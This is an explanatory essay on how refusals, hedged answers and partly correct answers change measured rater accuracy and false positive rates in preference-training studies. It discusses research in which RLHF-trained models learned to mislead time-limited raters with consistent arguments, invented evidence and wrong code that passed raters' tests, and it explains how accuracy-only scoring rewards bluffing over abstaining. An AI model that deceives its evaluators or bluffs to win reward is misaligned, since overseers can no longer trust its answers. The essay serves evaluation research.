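# How to count refusals, hedged answers and partly correct answers when raters are checked against ground truth

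## How raters' judgements are compared with ground truth

Preference training means training a language model on human judgements of which answers are better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or grade a model's answers. Developers then train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgements, and adjust the first model until its answers get high scores from the reward model. Most chat assistants have gone through some version of this training.

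People misjudge answers, so a model can earn higher scores either by being right more often or by being wrong in ways that people fail to notice. Researchers cannot tell which has happened from the scores alone. To find out, they need a second verdict on every answer, called the ground truth, which can come from an answer key, a suite of tests for a computer program, or experts who have as much time as they want. The raters are the people whose judgement the researchers are studying, and a rater approves an answer by judging it correct.

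Comparing a rater's judgement with the ground truth is easy when every answer is plainly right or plainly wrong. But models often decline to answer, hedge, or get only part of the answer right, and evaluators have to decide how to count these replies. That choice changes the headline figures, and in some cases it determines whether training appears to have made raters easier to fool.

### The four-cell table

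Two verdicts with two possible values each give a table of four cells. The letters stand for numbers of answers.

| | Raters approve | Raters do not approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by ground truth | a | b | a + b |
| Incorrect by ground truth | c | d | c + d |
| Total | a + c | b + d | n |

Studies of this kind mostly report three measures from the table:

- Accuracy is (a + b) / n, the correct answers divided by all questions. Raters have no influence on it.
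- The approval rate is (a + c) / n, the approved answers divided by all questions. Ground truth has no influence on it.
- The false positive rate is c / (c + d), the share of incorrect answers that raters approve. Correct answers do not enter into it.

The experimenter fixes n in advance, but c + d, the number of incorrect answers, depends on how often the model is wrong and on what the experimenter counts as wrong. The false positive rate is easily confused with its inverse, c / (a + c), which is the share of approved answers that are incorrect. The inverse is useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an approved answer, while the false positive rate is useful for judging whether raters can spot errors.

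A simple identity ties the measures together. Write t for the share of correct answers that raters approve, a / (a + b). Then

approval rate = accuracy × t + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate.

Approval can rise because the model is right more often, because raters recognise more of its correct answers, or because they approve more of its wrong answers. Only the last is a sign that the model has become more misleading.

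The rater can also be a machine. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with AI feedback in place of human feedback: a weaker model acted as judge, and its votes supplied the reward. The researchers kept the answer key out of this training and used it only to check the judge. To put all four cells into one number they used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

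MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

which equals 1 when judge and key always agree and sits near 0 when the judge's verdicts carry no information about the key's. When the model trained against the judge alone, its reward climbed while its accuracy and the coefficient both fell. It was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

### A study in which every answer has a place

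Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge, under a time limit, the answers language models gave before and after training, then checked those judgements against trusted answer keys.

One of Wen and colleagues' two tasks was reading comprehension, using questions from the QuALITY collection on passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They kept two of each question's four original options, the correct one and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes from human readers. Three to five people reading without a time limit had settled which option was correct. The model had to pick an option and argue for it. The raters saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide.

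The other task was programming, with problems from the APPS benchmark. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests, an average of 34. Raters had ten minutes and could write their own tests and run the program on them.

The researchers drew 250 questions for each task. The reading task had 35 freelance raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. The programming task had ten raters, all students of computer science or electronic engineering. Raters did not know which version of the model had produced an answer, and none saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and anything above 50 percent counted as approval, so "unsure" did not count as approval.

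Wen and colleagues did three training runs, two for reading and one for programming. One reading run used a task-specific reward model, built from human evaluations of answers and arguments on the same kind of question. The other used a general reward model, built from the votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two models. There was no large set of human judgements for programming, so the researchers simulated human preferences for that run. Raters in a pilot study had tested programs on simple inputs, with an average of 2.4 tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between different raters' verdicts (0.63).

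| Training run | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The error rate here is (b + c) / n, the share of all verdicts that disagree with the key. Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape a model's behaviour, reports a loss of 1.8 points for the general reward model. Approval therefore rose while the models got no better at the task, and the identity above implies that the extra approvals came mostly from rater errors.

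Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rates, unlike the other figures in the table, only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Otherwise the two rates would have covered different questions, and one version could have looked more convincing only because its questions were harder or easier. The reading task has only two options per question, so when both versions are wrong they have chosen the same option and differ only in their arguments. The restriction reduces the sample from 250 questions to what appears to be about 100 for each false positive rate, since 200 of the 250 were balanced between questions both versions got right and questions both got wrong. The other 50 were questions that only one version got right, and the researchers reweighted the whole set to estimate correctness, approval and the error rate.

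The researchers also checked whether lower effort or a few gullible raters could explain the result. In the reading task, raters used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained version (558 seconds against 540). Between 71 and 90 percent of raters, depending on the run, made more errors after the model was trained. A paired test gave p-values of 0.003 for both reading runs and 0.049 for programming, which had only ten raters. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for true correctness, on a subset of 160 questions, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less. The raters' comments on the reading answers are consistent with these results. The untrained model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other, which is easy to notice, whereas the trained model argued consistently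 and supported its answers with invented evidence that people found believable.

Ground truth can also be wrong, especially in programming, where a program may pass every test and still fail on an untested input. For *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), a paper on a program-writing system, researchers read one passing program for each of 50 APPS problems that a small model had solved, and found that 60% of the programs were wrong. The paper calls this a false positive rate, but, with the tests treated as the rater, it is the share of accepted programs that are wrong rather than the share of wrong programs that are accepted. The figure is surely too high for a model with a single try, because the small model had 10,000 tries at each problem and so had many chances to produce a wrong program that passed. The errors are also mostly wrong programs counted as correct. Wen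 and colleagues' ground truth probably includes some of these, which inflates the accuracy figures. The false positive rate depends only on programs that fail the tests, and a program that fails a sound test is wrong.

### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had meant to build on the study's code, and found that its training runs for the reading task cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question, and it rated the text insufficient for 88.6 percent of the training examples and 86.4 percent of the validation examples. The reward model was given none of the story, and scored each argument using only the question, the two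 options and the argument itself.

A model in this position mostly cannot find the right answer and would not be reliably rewarded for finding it, so about the only way it can improve is to argue more smoothly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the resulting models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98 percent of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take longer texts, and told the model to reason before answering rather than after. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original run it had gone from about 52 to about 50 percent. When they put the truncation back and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and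 falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore account for part of the large difference between the original and repaired runs, but the team did not have the computing budget to find out which.

The critics also repaired only one of the three runs and did not repeat the human study, so they did not recheck the most striking part of the original result. A model that is right 72 percent of the time still makes errors, and without raters nobody can tell whether those errors are more or less convincing than before. For programming, the critics found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards dense, unreadable code. They would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect there.

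Chandna and colleagues published a reply from Wen and colleagues alongside the critique. Wen and colleagues say that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate and meant to simulate poor supervision, and that they never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They add that truncation is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may have to accept it. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate a human judge who has no time to check a long text. They write that "intentionality is a spectrum" and stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

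The reply argues fairly that real rewards can fail to reflect whether an answer is true. It gives less support for describing the training as standard practice, a description the 2024 paper relied on heavily. An appendix to the paper lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include the story, but according to the critics it doesn't mention the truncation anywhere. The safest reading is that the human measurements are sound but the cause of the result is in doubt. Raters who could see the full passage did approve more of the trained models' wrong answers. It is still unclear how much of that increase ordinary preference training would produce with a model that can see the text it is answering questions about.

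### Replies that fit neither row

Wen and colleagues could place every answer in the table because both tasks scored answers as either correct or incorrect. A program that failed any of its tests counted as incorrect, however many it passed. In the reading task, the model had to choose one of two options and could not decline. If the critics' estimate is right, the model lacked the information it needed in nearly nine cases out of ten, so "the extract does not say" would very often have been a reasonable answer had it been allowed.

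Even with this format, some replies in the reruns contained no readable answer. In the repaired version, the model had to reason first and sometimes ran out of room before it reached a conclusion. Accuracy during that training run rose from 36 to 70 percent. Guessing between two options should give about 50 percent, so the low starting point would make sense if the scoring script counted unfinished replies as incorrect.

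Questions put to an ordinary assistant produce such cases all the time, and they come in three main kinds.

A refusal is a reply that gives no answer to compare with the key. For example, a model asked what year the Brooklyn Bridge opened might reply, "I don't have reliable information about that." This is an abstention, a refusal due to uncertainty. Refusals also occur because a model's developers have ruled out a subject, or because an error made the output unusable, as with the unfinished replies above. A question is attempted if the model gave an answer that can be right or wrong.

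A hedged answer commits to something but adds a caveat or a statement of doubt, as in "I think it was 1885, though I may be misremembering." The bridge opened in 1883, so this answer is wrong, but the reader was warned, and it would be odd to treat it the same as a flat assertion of 1885. Hedged answers can also be right ("probably 1883").

A partly correct answer has some parts right and others wrong or missing. For example, a model asked who designed the Brooklyn Bridge and when it opened might reply, "John Roebling designed it, and it opened in 1889." The designer is right, but the bridge opened in 1883. Longer answers are very often partly correct, because each added statement may be wrong.

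Refusals, hedged answers and partly correct answers can overlap. A model may hedge an answer that is only partly correct, or answer one part of a question and refuse the other.

### An invented data set

Here we apply different ways of counting to the same invented data set. A model answers 200 questions before preference training and the same 200 afterwards, and raters judge whether each reply is correct. To keep the arithmetic simple, every reply belongs to exactly one kind, and all the replies in the hedged row are wrong.

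| Kind of reply | Replies before | Replies after | Raters approve | Approvals before | Approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 80 | 90% | 72 | 72 |
| Confidently wrong | 20 | 70 | 50% | 10 | 35 |
| Hedged and wrong | 20 | 10 | 30% | 6 | 3 |
| Partly correct | 20 | 30 | 60% | 12 | 18 |
| Refused | 60 | 10 | 10% | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | | 106 | 129 |

The approval rates are guesses at what hurried raters might do. Raters approve half of the confidently wrong answers, which is within the range that Wen and colleagues measured. A caveat makes some raters less willing to approve an answer. They approve a half-right answer more often than not, because a rater who checks the correct half may stop there. The rate for refusals is 10 percent rather than zero because a rater who believes that a question has no answer may well mark "I don't know" as correct.

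The table deliberately holds the model's knowledge and the raters' behaviour constant. The model gives 80 fully correct answers both before and after training. The raters approve each kind of reply at exactly the same rate both times, so training has not made any kind of reply more convincing. Only the answer mix changes, meaning the share of each kind of reply in the model's output. Refusals fall from 60 to 10 and the number of caveats halves, and the replies given instead are mostly confident and wrong.

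Overall approval nevertheless rises from 106 of 200 replies (53 percent) to 129 (64.5 percent). Approvals rise by 25 for confident errors and by 6 for partly correct answers, but fall by a combined 8 for hedged answers and refusals, for a net increase of 23.

The approval rate depends only on the raters' verdicts, so it stays the same however refusals, hedged answers and partly correct answers are classified. The false positive rate does depend on their classification. The table of verdicts has two rows but the data set has five kinds of reply, so a coding rule has to assign each kind to a class. Depending on that rule, the number of incorrect answers ranges from 20 to 120 before training and from 70 to 120 after it.

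## Counting every answer that is not correct as incorrect

The simplest coding rule puts a reply in the correct row if it is fully correct by the answer key and in the incorrect row otherwise. The incorrect row includes wrong years stated with or without a caveat, half-right answers and refusals. In the invented data set, this rule puts 80 replies in the correct row and 120 in the incorrect row both before and after training, so accuracy stays at 40 percent.

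One argument for the rule is that a refusal leaves the person who asked without an answer. Someone who asks when the Brooklyn Bridge opened and gets "I don't have reliable information about that" still has to look elsewhere. If the model's purpose is to answer questions, it failed to do so here.

The rule also keeps every question in the denominator. Suppose a model answers only the 20 easiest of 200 questions and gets 19 right. It is right on 95 percent of the questions it attempted, but its accuracy under this rule is 9.5 percent. A developer therefore can't raise a model's score by training it to decline hard questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue against right-or-wrong scoring, but they grant that it combines two desirable things, how accurate a model's answers are and how many of the questions it answers.

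Finally, the rule leaves little to the labeller's discretion. The labeller still has to decide whether "probably 1883" counts as correct, but doesn't have to sort the remaining replies into refusals, hedges and near misses.

Graders still need some discretion when a question has no knowable answer. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can combine facts they already know, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the answers. They told each model to reply "insufficient evidence" if it was genuinely uncertain. Some questions were about fictional entities, which no model could have learned about. A team member regraded a sample without seeing Gemini's grades. In 46 of 50 cases involving fictional entities, this person judged the model right to decline, while Gemini had marked it incorrect because the reply didn't match the fictional name in the answer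 key. On ordinary history questions, Gemini sometimes made the opposite mistake and accepted "insufficient evidence" when the question had an answer. The researchers had excluded the fictional questions from their main results, so the disagreement over them didn't affect those results, but a coding rule has to specify in advance which questions a model is right to decline.

### How common the rule is

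Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks used in mid-2025 by four prominent leaderboards: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The benchmarks range from multiple-choice exams, such as *MMLU-Pro* (2024), to tests of repairing real software.

| How the benchmark scores a reply | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
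| Multiple choice or exact match | BIG-Bench Hard | None |
| Equivalence to a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Multiple choice or equivalence to a reference answer | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Unit tests on a software repair | SWE-bench | None |
| Automatic checks that a text follows instructions | IFEval | None |
| Ten-point rubric applied by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

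Nine of the ten benchmarks use right-or-wrong scoring and give no credit for admitting ignorance. IFEval differs slightly from the other eight because its tasks are things like writing a summary without commas, where a model rarely has reason to say that it doesn't know.

WildBench, the exception, may also favour guessing. It uses real conversations with users, and its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations (plausible falsehoods that a model invents). Kalai and colleagues infer that "I don't know" could score below an answer containing invented facts. They infer this from the rubric's wording, not from a test of how the grading model applies it.

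Critics of the rule chose these ten benchmarks, so they are not a random sample, but Google and OpenAI both publish results on several of them when they release models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four older and very widely used tests, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, also do not reward abstention. There are exceptions outside the headline leaderboards. BBQ, a test of social bias that HELM includes on its safety leaderboard, has many questions for which "I don't know" is the correct option. For example, one question describes a Christian and a Muslim both running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb.

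### What evaluation code does with unreadable replies

Scoring scripts sometimes depart from this rule. The MMLU-Pro script searches the model's output for a phrase such as "the answer is (C)". If it finds none, it tries a second pattern, and if that fails too, it picks one of the options at random so that, according to the paper, every question has an answer. With ten options, a refusal or a garbled reply then has a one in ten chance of counting as correct.

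This can distort a comparison before and after training. If the invented data set consisted of ten-option questions and the researchers used this script, about 6 of the 60 refusals before training would be counted as correct by chance, and about 1 of the 10 afterwards. Accuracy would seem to fall from 43 to 40.5 percent, although the model itself gave as many correct answers as before. The raters would see the refusals themselves and reject most of them, so most of the refusals counted as correct would enter the table as correct answers that the raters had failed to recognise.

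*ABCD* (2026), a paper on biases in multiple-choice testing, adapts the MMLU-Pro procedure. Instead of choosing an option at random, it matches the last sentence of the output to the option it most resembles. This is sensible for an answer in an unexpected format, but it presumably also counts a refusal as choosing whichever option has the most similar wording. When a model gives no answer at all, the procedure still picks an option at random.

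### Why guessing always pays

Kalai and colleagues mainly object to the incentives this scoring creates, and they state the objection as a small theorem, Observation 1. They define a grader as binary if it gives every reply either 0 or 1, gives 0 to every abstention, and gives 1 to at least one possible reply. Any uncertainty the model has about the grader is only about which replies score 1. They show that, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, abstaining never maximises its expected score.

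An abstention always scores 0. The expected score of any other reply is the probability the model assigns to that reply being right. At least one of the finitely many possible answers must be right, so these probabilities add up to at least 1 and can't all be zero. Some answer therefore has a positive expected score, which is higher than the score for abstaining.

A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right with any date it names. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses can expect about 2.7 correct answers and 997 false ones, while a model that always says "I don't know" gives no correct answers and no false ones. Right-or-wrong scoring ranks the guessing model higher, though only by this small margin. A stated penalty for errors could reverse the order.

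The theorem assumes that some answer other than an abstention earns the point, which fails for questions like the bomb example in BBQ, where declining to name a culprit is correct. It also assumes that the model can list the possible answers. A multiple-choice question lists them, so even a blind guess has a decent chance of being correct. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* therefore treats the argument as stronger for multiple choice than for open questions, where a guess helps only if the model has some relevant information. A blind guess at the title of a doctoral dissertation is worth nothing in practice, even if the theorem gives it a value slightly above zero.

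The theorem is also only about scores. It applies to behaviour only if developers use such scores to train models or choose between them. Kalai and colleagues say that they do, and that a careful model therefore loses out to a bluffing one with the same knowledge. This is plausible for public benchmarks, but a study of human raters is different because the reward there comes from approval.

However, rater approval can favour guessing even more strongly. In the invented data set, raters approve 90 percent of correct answers, 50 percent of confident errors and 10 percent of refusals. A guess with probability p of being right is approved with probability 0.5 + 0.4p, so even a guess with no chance of being right is approved five times as often as a refusal. Training on such judgements would push a model towards bluffing, whichever coding rule the researchers later used. Under the rule in this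 section, they would not see the change, because reported accuracy would be 40 percent both before and after training.

### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion to Kalai and colleagues' paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 percent of the questions correctly, and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75 percent of the questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to only 26 percent because it declined to answer about half of them. OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between no answer and a wrong one.

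Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, repeated the comparison on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They added a condition in which the prompt told the models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess.

| Model and condition | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
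| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini led by 4.6 points without the instruction, but GPT-5-mini led by 1.6 points with it, and both differences were statistically significant. The original ranking therefore depended more on how often each model guessed than on its knowledge.

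The same table partly supports the rule. If the prompt makes clear that models should guess, almost none of them refuse, and accuracy becomes a reasonable measure of their knowledge. Critics can object that guessing also adds many wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining, its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. Fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right, which suggests that most of its refusals were justified.

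The 2026 paper also shows how the rule can lower a model's score even when the model has improved. The researchers had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice, and made them abstain if the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four models, for example from 71 to 61 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 49 to 42 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. But the published scores imply that wrong answers fell by much more, from 28 to 9 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44 to 14 percent for GPT-5.

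### How refusals dilute the false positive rate

Counting refusals as incorrect makes raters seem better at spotting incorrect answers than they are, a problem the benchmark literature has no reason to discuss. Raters rarely approve a refusal, since "I don't know" is easy to recognise as not being a correct answer. Refusals therefore add many replies to the denominator of the false positive rate and hardly any to the numerator. The effect is larger when the model refuses often.

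In the invented data set, before training, raters approve 10 confident errors, 6 hedged errors, 12 partly correct answers and 6 refusals. That makes 34 false positives out of 120 incorrect replies, or 28.3 percent. After training, they approve 35, 3, 18 and 1 respectively, which makes 57 out of 120, or 47.5 percent. The rate rises by 19 percentage points, although the raters treat each kind of reply exactly as they did before.

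To see why, write r for the share of incorrect replies that are refusals, q for the share of refusals that raters approve, and f for the share of other incorrect replies that they approve. Then

false positive rate = r × q + (1 − r) × f.

Because q is 10 percent and f is several times higher, the result depends heavily on r, which falls from a half to a twelfth. If training instead made a model more cautious, for example by teaching it to decline medical questions, r would rise and the raters would seem to have become better at catching errors.

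A rise of 19 points is about the same as the 18.3 points Wen and colleagues measured for programming. Refusals can't explain their reading result, because that task didn't allow them. But a study that used the same measure on an ordinary assistant that can decline to answer could report an effect of that size with no change in how convincing the assistant's errors were.

Wen and colleagues guard against this problem by computing the rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. That would not help here, because this coding rule counts a refusal as wrong, so a question that the model refused before training and answered with a confident falsehood afterwards stays in. If the 80 correct answers in the invented data set are to the same questions before and after training, the restriction keeps all of the other 120 questions, and the two rates are still 28.3 and 47.5 percent.

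Of the 34 false positives before training, 6 are refusals that a rater marked as correct. These refusals did not lead anyone to believe a false date, which is the usual concern when raters approve an incorrect answer.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the rule can accept this arithmetic and still keep the rule. In their view, users can see that a refusal is a failure but may miss a confident error. A model that replaces refusals with confident errors has therefore become more misleading, and a measure of how often raters miss failures should rise. In the invented data set, the number of failures that raters approve really does increase, from 34 to 57.

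They can point to a parallel in Wen and colleagues' programming results. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after training some wrong programs passed every test the raters tried. Hardly anyone would object that the obviously broken programs had diluted the raters' error rate before training, because the researchers were looking for a shift from obvious failures to hidden ones.

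The parallel holds only partly, because raters had to catch an error in a broken program, and a refusal has no error to catch. The rise to 47.5 percent is therefore good evidence that users of the trained model will accept more bad replies, but poor evidence that its errors have become more persuasive or that raters have become worse at spotting them. Wen and colleagues interpret their own increase as a sign that training makes wrong outputs more convincing. To draw that conclusion about a model that can refuse, one would have to separate the causes of the rise.

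The defenders suggest reporting a refusal rate beside the main figure. In the invented data set, the refusal rate would fall from 30 to 5 percent, and an attentive reader would see that the two false positive rates describe very different sets of replies. This works better for a research paper than for a leaderboard. Humanity's Last Exam already reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, but accuracy remains its primary metric. Kalai and colleagues doubt that such secondary measures can outweigh the main score.

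Researchers could also use the instruction from the 2026 experiment and tell both versions of the model always to give a best guess. That would remove most refusals, and most of the dilution with them. It would also change what the study measures, because people seldom tell an assistant to guess, and preference training may have altered how the model chooses between guessing and declining.

If the researchers let the model decline to answer, a reader can't undo the dilution using the refusal rate alone. The reader also needs the number of refusals that raters approved, which was 6 before training and 1 after it in the invented data set.

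## Leaving refusals out of the count

People worry about false positives because a rater who approves a wrong answer has come to believe something false. That requires an answer containing a false claim, and a refusal contains none. If a model is asked about the Brooklyn Bridge and replies "I don't have reliable information about that," a rater who marks the reply as correct has not accepted a wrong date, and a rater who rejects it has not caught an error. By this argument, refusals belong in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the false positive rate. Leaving them out also prevents the dilution that comes from counting them as incorrect.

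The argument also applies to accuracy, but less well. A refusal contains no answer to mark right or wrong, so it seems fair to measure accuracy only on the questions the model answers. But the model also determines which questions those are, and most objections to the rule are based on this.

### Rates on attempted questions

Let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of attempted answers that are not fully correct, and R the number of refusals, so that n = C + W + R. If raters approve w of the W incorrect answers, then

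accuracy on attempted questions = C / (C + W)

false positive rate on attempted questions = w / W.

Accuracy on attempted questions (attempted accuracy, for short) equals ordinary accuracy divided by the share of questions the model attempts. A model can raise it by declining every question on which its chance of being right is below its current average. Some benchmarks therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, called F1:

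F1 = 2 × accuracy × attempted accuracy / (accuracy + attempted accuracy) = 2C / (2C + 2W + R).

In the second form, a refusal adds half as much to the denominator as a wrong answer does. F1 still rewards a good deal of guessing, because replacing a refusal with a guess raises the expected score whenever the guess's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 50 percent therefore gains, on average, from any guess with more than a 25 percent chance of being right.

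In the invented data set, the model attempts 140 questions before training and 190 afterwards.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 80/200 (40.0%) | 80/200 (40.0%) |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 80/140 (57.1%) | 80/190 (42.1%) |
| F1 | 160/340 (47.1%) | 160/390 (41.0%) |
| False positive rate, refusals counted as incorrect | 34/120 (28.3%) | 57/120 (47.5%) |
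| False positive rate on attempted questions | 28/60 (46.7%) | 56/110 (50.9%) |

Attempted accuracy falls by 15 points because the trained model makes 50 more attempts and gets no more answers right. The false positive rate now rises by only 4 points instead of 19. This is much closer to the truth, since the raters treat each kind of reply exactly as before. Those 4 points come from a change in the mix of incorrect answers. Raters approve only 30 percent of hedged answers, which fall from 20 of 60 incorrect answers to 10 of 110. That change alone would raise the rate by about 6 points. Among the other incorrect answers, the share that are partly correct falls from 50 to 30 percent. Raters approve partly correct answers more often than confident errors, so this lowers the rate by about 2 points.

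The steadier rate hides an increase in approved errors. Raters approve 28 incorrect answers before training and 56 afterwards, so someone relying on their approval would accept twice as many bad answers. The rate barely moves because its denominator has nearly doubled too. It measures how convincing a typical error is, so a reader who wants to know how many convincing errors the model produces needs the count.

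### Each model picks its own questions

Leaving refusals out means that each model is scored only on the questions it answers, which aren't a random sample of the test. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA, fewer than one in ten of its additional answers were right. The questions it had declined were much harder for it than the ones it had answered.

*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with prompts from real conversations. The study sorted the prompts into three tiers, and the hard tier contained prompts that had drawn false or unverifiable statements from the strongest models in the source data. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused nearly 10 percent of the hard prompts, a higher share than in the other tiers. The study's main measure, which excludes refused prompts, was the share of a reply's statements that web evidence supports.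 Gemini's score therefore left out more of the hard prompts than its competitors' scores did.

Not every refusal marks a hard question, though. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read Gemini's refusals and judged that a quarter had no valid reason. For example, the model treated a request for studies on the interval between COVID vaccines as a request for medical advice. Such refusals remove questions because of their subject, and some of those questions may be easy. Training that makes a model less cautious about medicine could add easy questions to the count and raise attempted accuracy even if the model had learned nothing.

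*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of measure can change a ranking. One of its benchmarks has 2,104 short factual questions that models must answer from memory. Wikipedia contains all the answers, but the researchers kept only questions that five open-weight models had failed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded every reply three times as correct, incorrect, not attempted or unknown. "Unknown" meant that the grader could not tell whether the reply matched the answer key. Four OpenAI models from 2025 show how the ranking can change.

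| Model | Accuracy | Attempted accuracy | F1 | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0% | 58.2% | 57.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 64.3% | 59.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 48.7% | 45.8% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 49.6% | 24.2% | 67.6% |

The last column, which the benchmark calls "hedging rate", counts refusals. o3 leads GPT-5 by 1.3 points in accuracy, a gap within the margin of error, but trails it by 6.1 points in attempted accuracy. The reversal seems reasonable here because GPT-5 gave up very few correct answers and avoided about 10 wrong ones per 100 questions. If GPT-5 had attempted as many questions as o3, it would have needed to get only a little more than a tenth of the extra ones right to match o3's accuracy.

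Ranking GPT-5-mini above GPT-5.1 is harder to defend. GPT-5.1 answered nearly three times as many questions correctly, but GPT-5-mini has slightly higher attempted accuracy because it declined to answer two-thirds of the questions. GPT-5.1 is well ahead again on F1. Cheng and colleagues observe that ordinary accuracy rewards guessing and attempted accuracy rewards declining, and they keep ordinary accuracy as their primary measure.

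Selection can also distort the false positive rate. A question that is hard for the model may also be hard for the rater to check. If training leads the model to attempt such questions, raters may approve a larger share of its errors even if it writes no more persuasively than before. The invented data set avoids this problem by holding the approval rates constant, which a real study could not do.

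One remedy is to compare the two versions only on questions that both attempted. Suppose the ten questions the trained model refuses in the invented data set are among the 60 refused before training, and the 80 correct answers are to the same questions both times. Both versions then attempted 140 of the same questions, and each answered 57.1 percent of those correctly. The 15-point fall in accuracy came entirely from the 50 newly attempted questions.

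Wen and colleagues' restriction to questions that both versions got wrong also works better now. It keeps 60 questions, down from 120 when refusals counted as incorrect. The false positive rate on those 60 is 46.7 percent before training and between 46.7 and 55 percent afterwards, depending on which of the trained model's errors fall on these questions.

This comparison tests only whether training made errors more convincing on questions the model would have attempted anyway. It leaves out the 50 questions that the model used to decline and now gets wrong or only partly right, although that change was the main effect of training in the invented data set. It also halves the sample of errors, which matters in a study with only a few hundred questions.

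### Inconclusive verdicts in firearms examination

Forensic scientists have argued over the same choice for years. Firearms examiners compare the microscopic marks on two fired bullets or cartridge cases. They report an identification if they think the same gun fired both, an elimination if they think different guns did, and an inconclusive verdict if they cannot tell. Researchers test examiners on pairs of known origin. American judges ordinarily consider a technique's error rate when deciding whether to admit expert testimony, so how researchers count inconclusive verdicts can affect what a jury hears.

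Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, tested 228 trained examiners on 1,811 pairs of cartridge cases.

| True origin | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 851 | 59 | 1 | 911 |
| Different guns | 5 | 323 | 572 | 900 |

When only conclusive verdicts were counted, the examiners correctly judged 99.9 percent of the same-gun pairs and 99.1 percent of the different-gun pairs. With inconclusive verdicts in the denominator, these rates fell to 93.4 and 63.5 percent. The second rate fell much further because examiners gave inconclusive verdicts on 36 percent of the different-gun pairs but only 6.5 percent of the same-gun pairs. The false positive rate, the share of different-gun pairs that examiners wrongly identified as a match, fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 percent when inconclusive verdicts were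 included.

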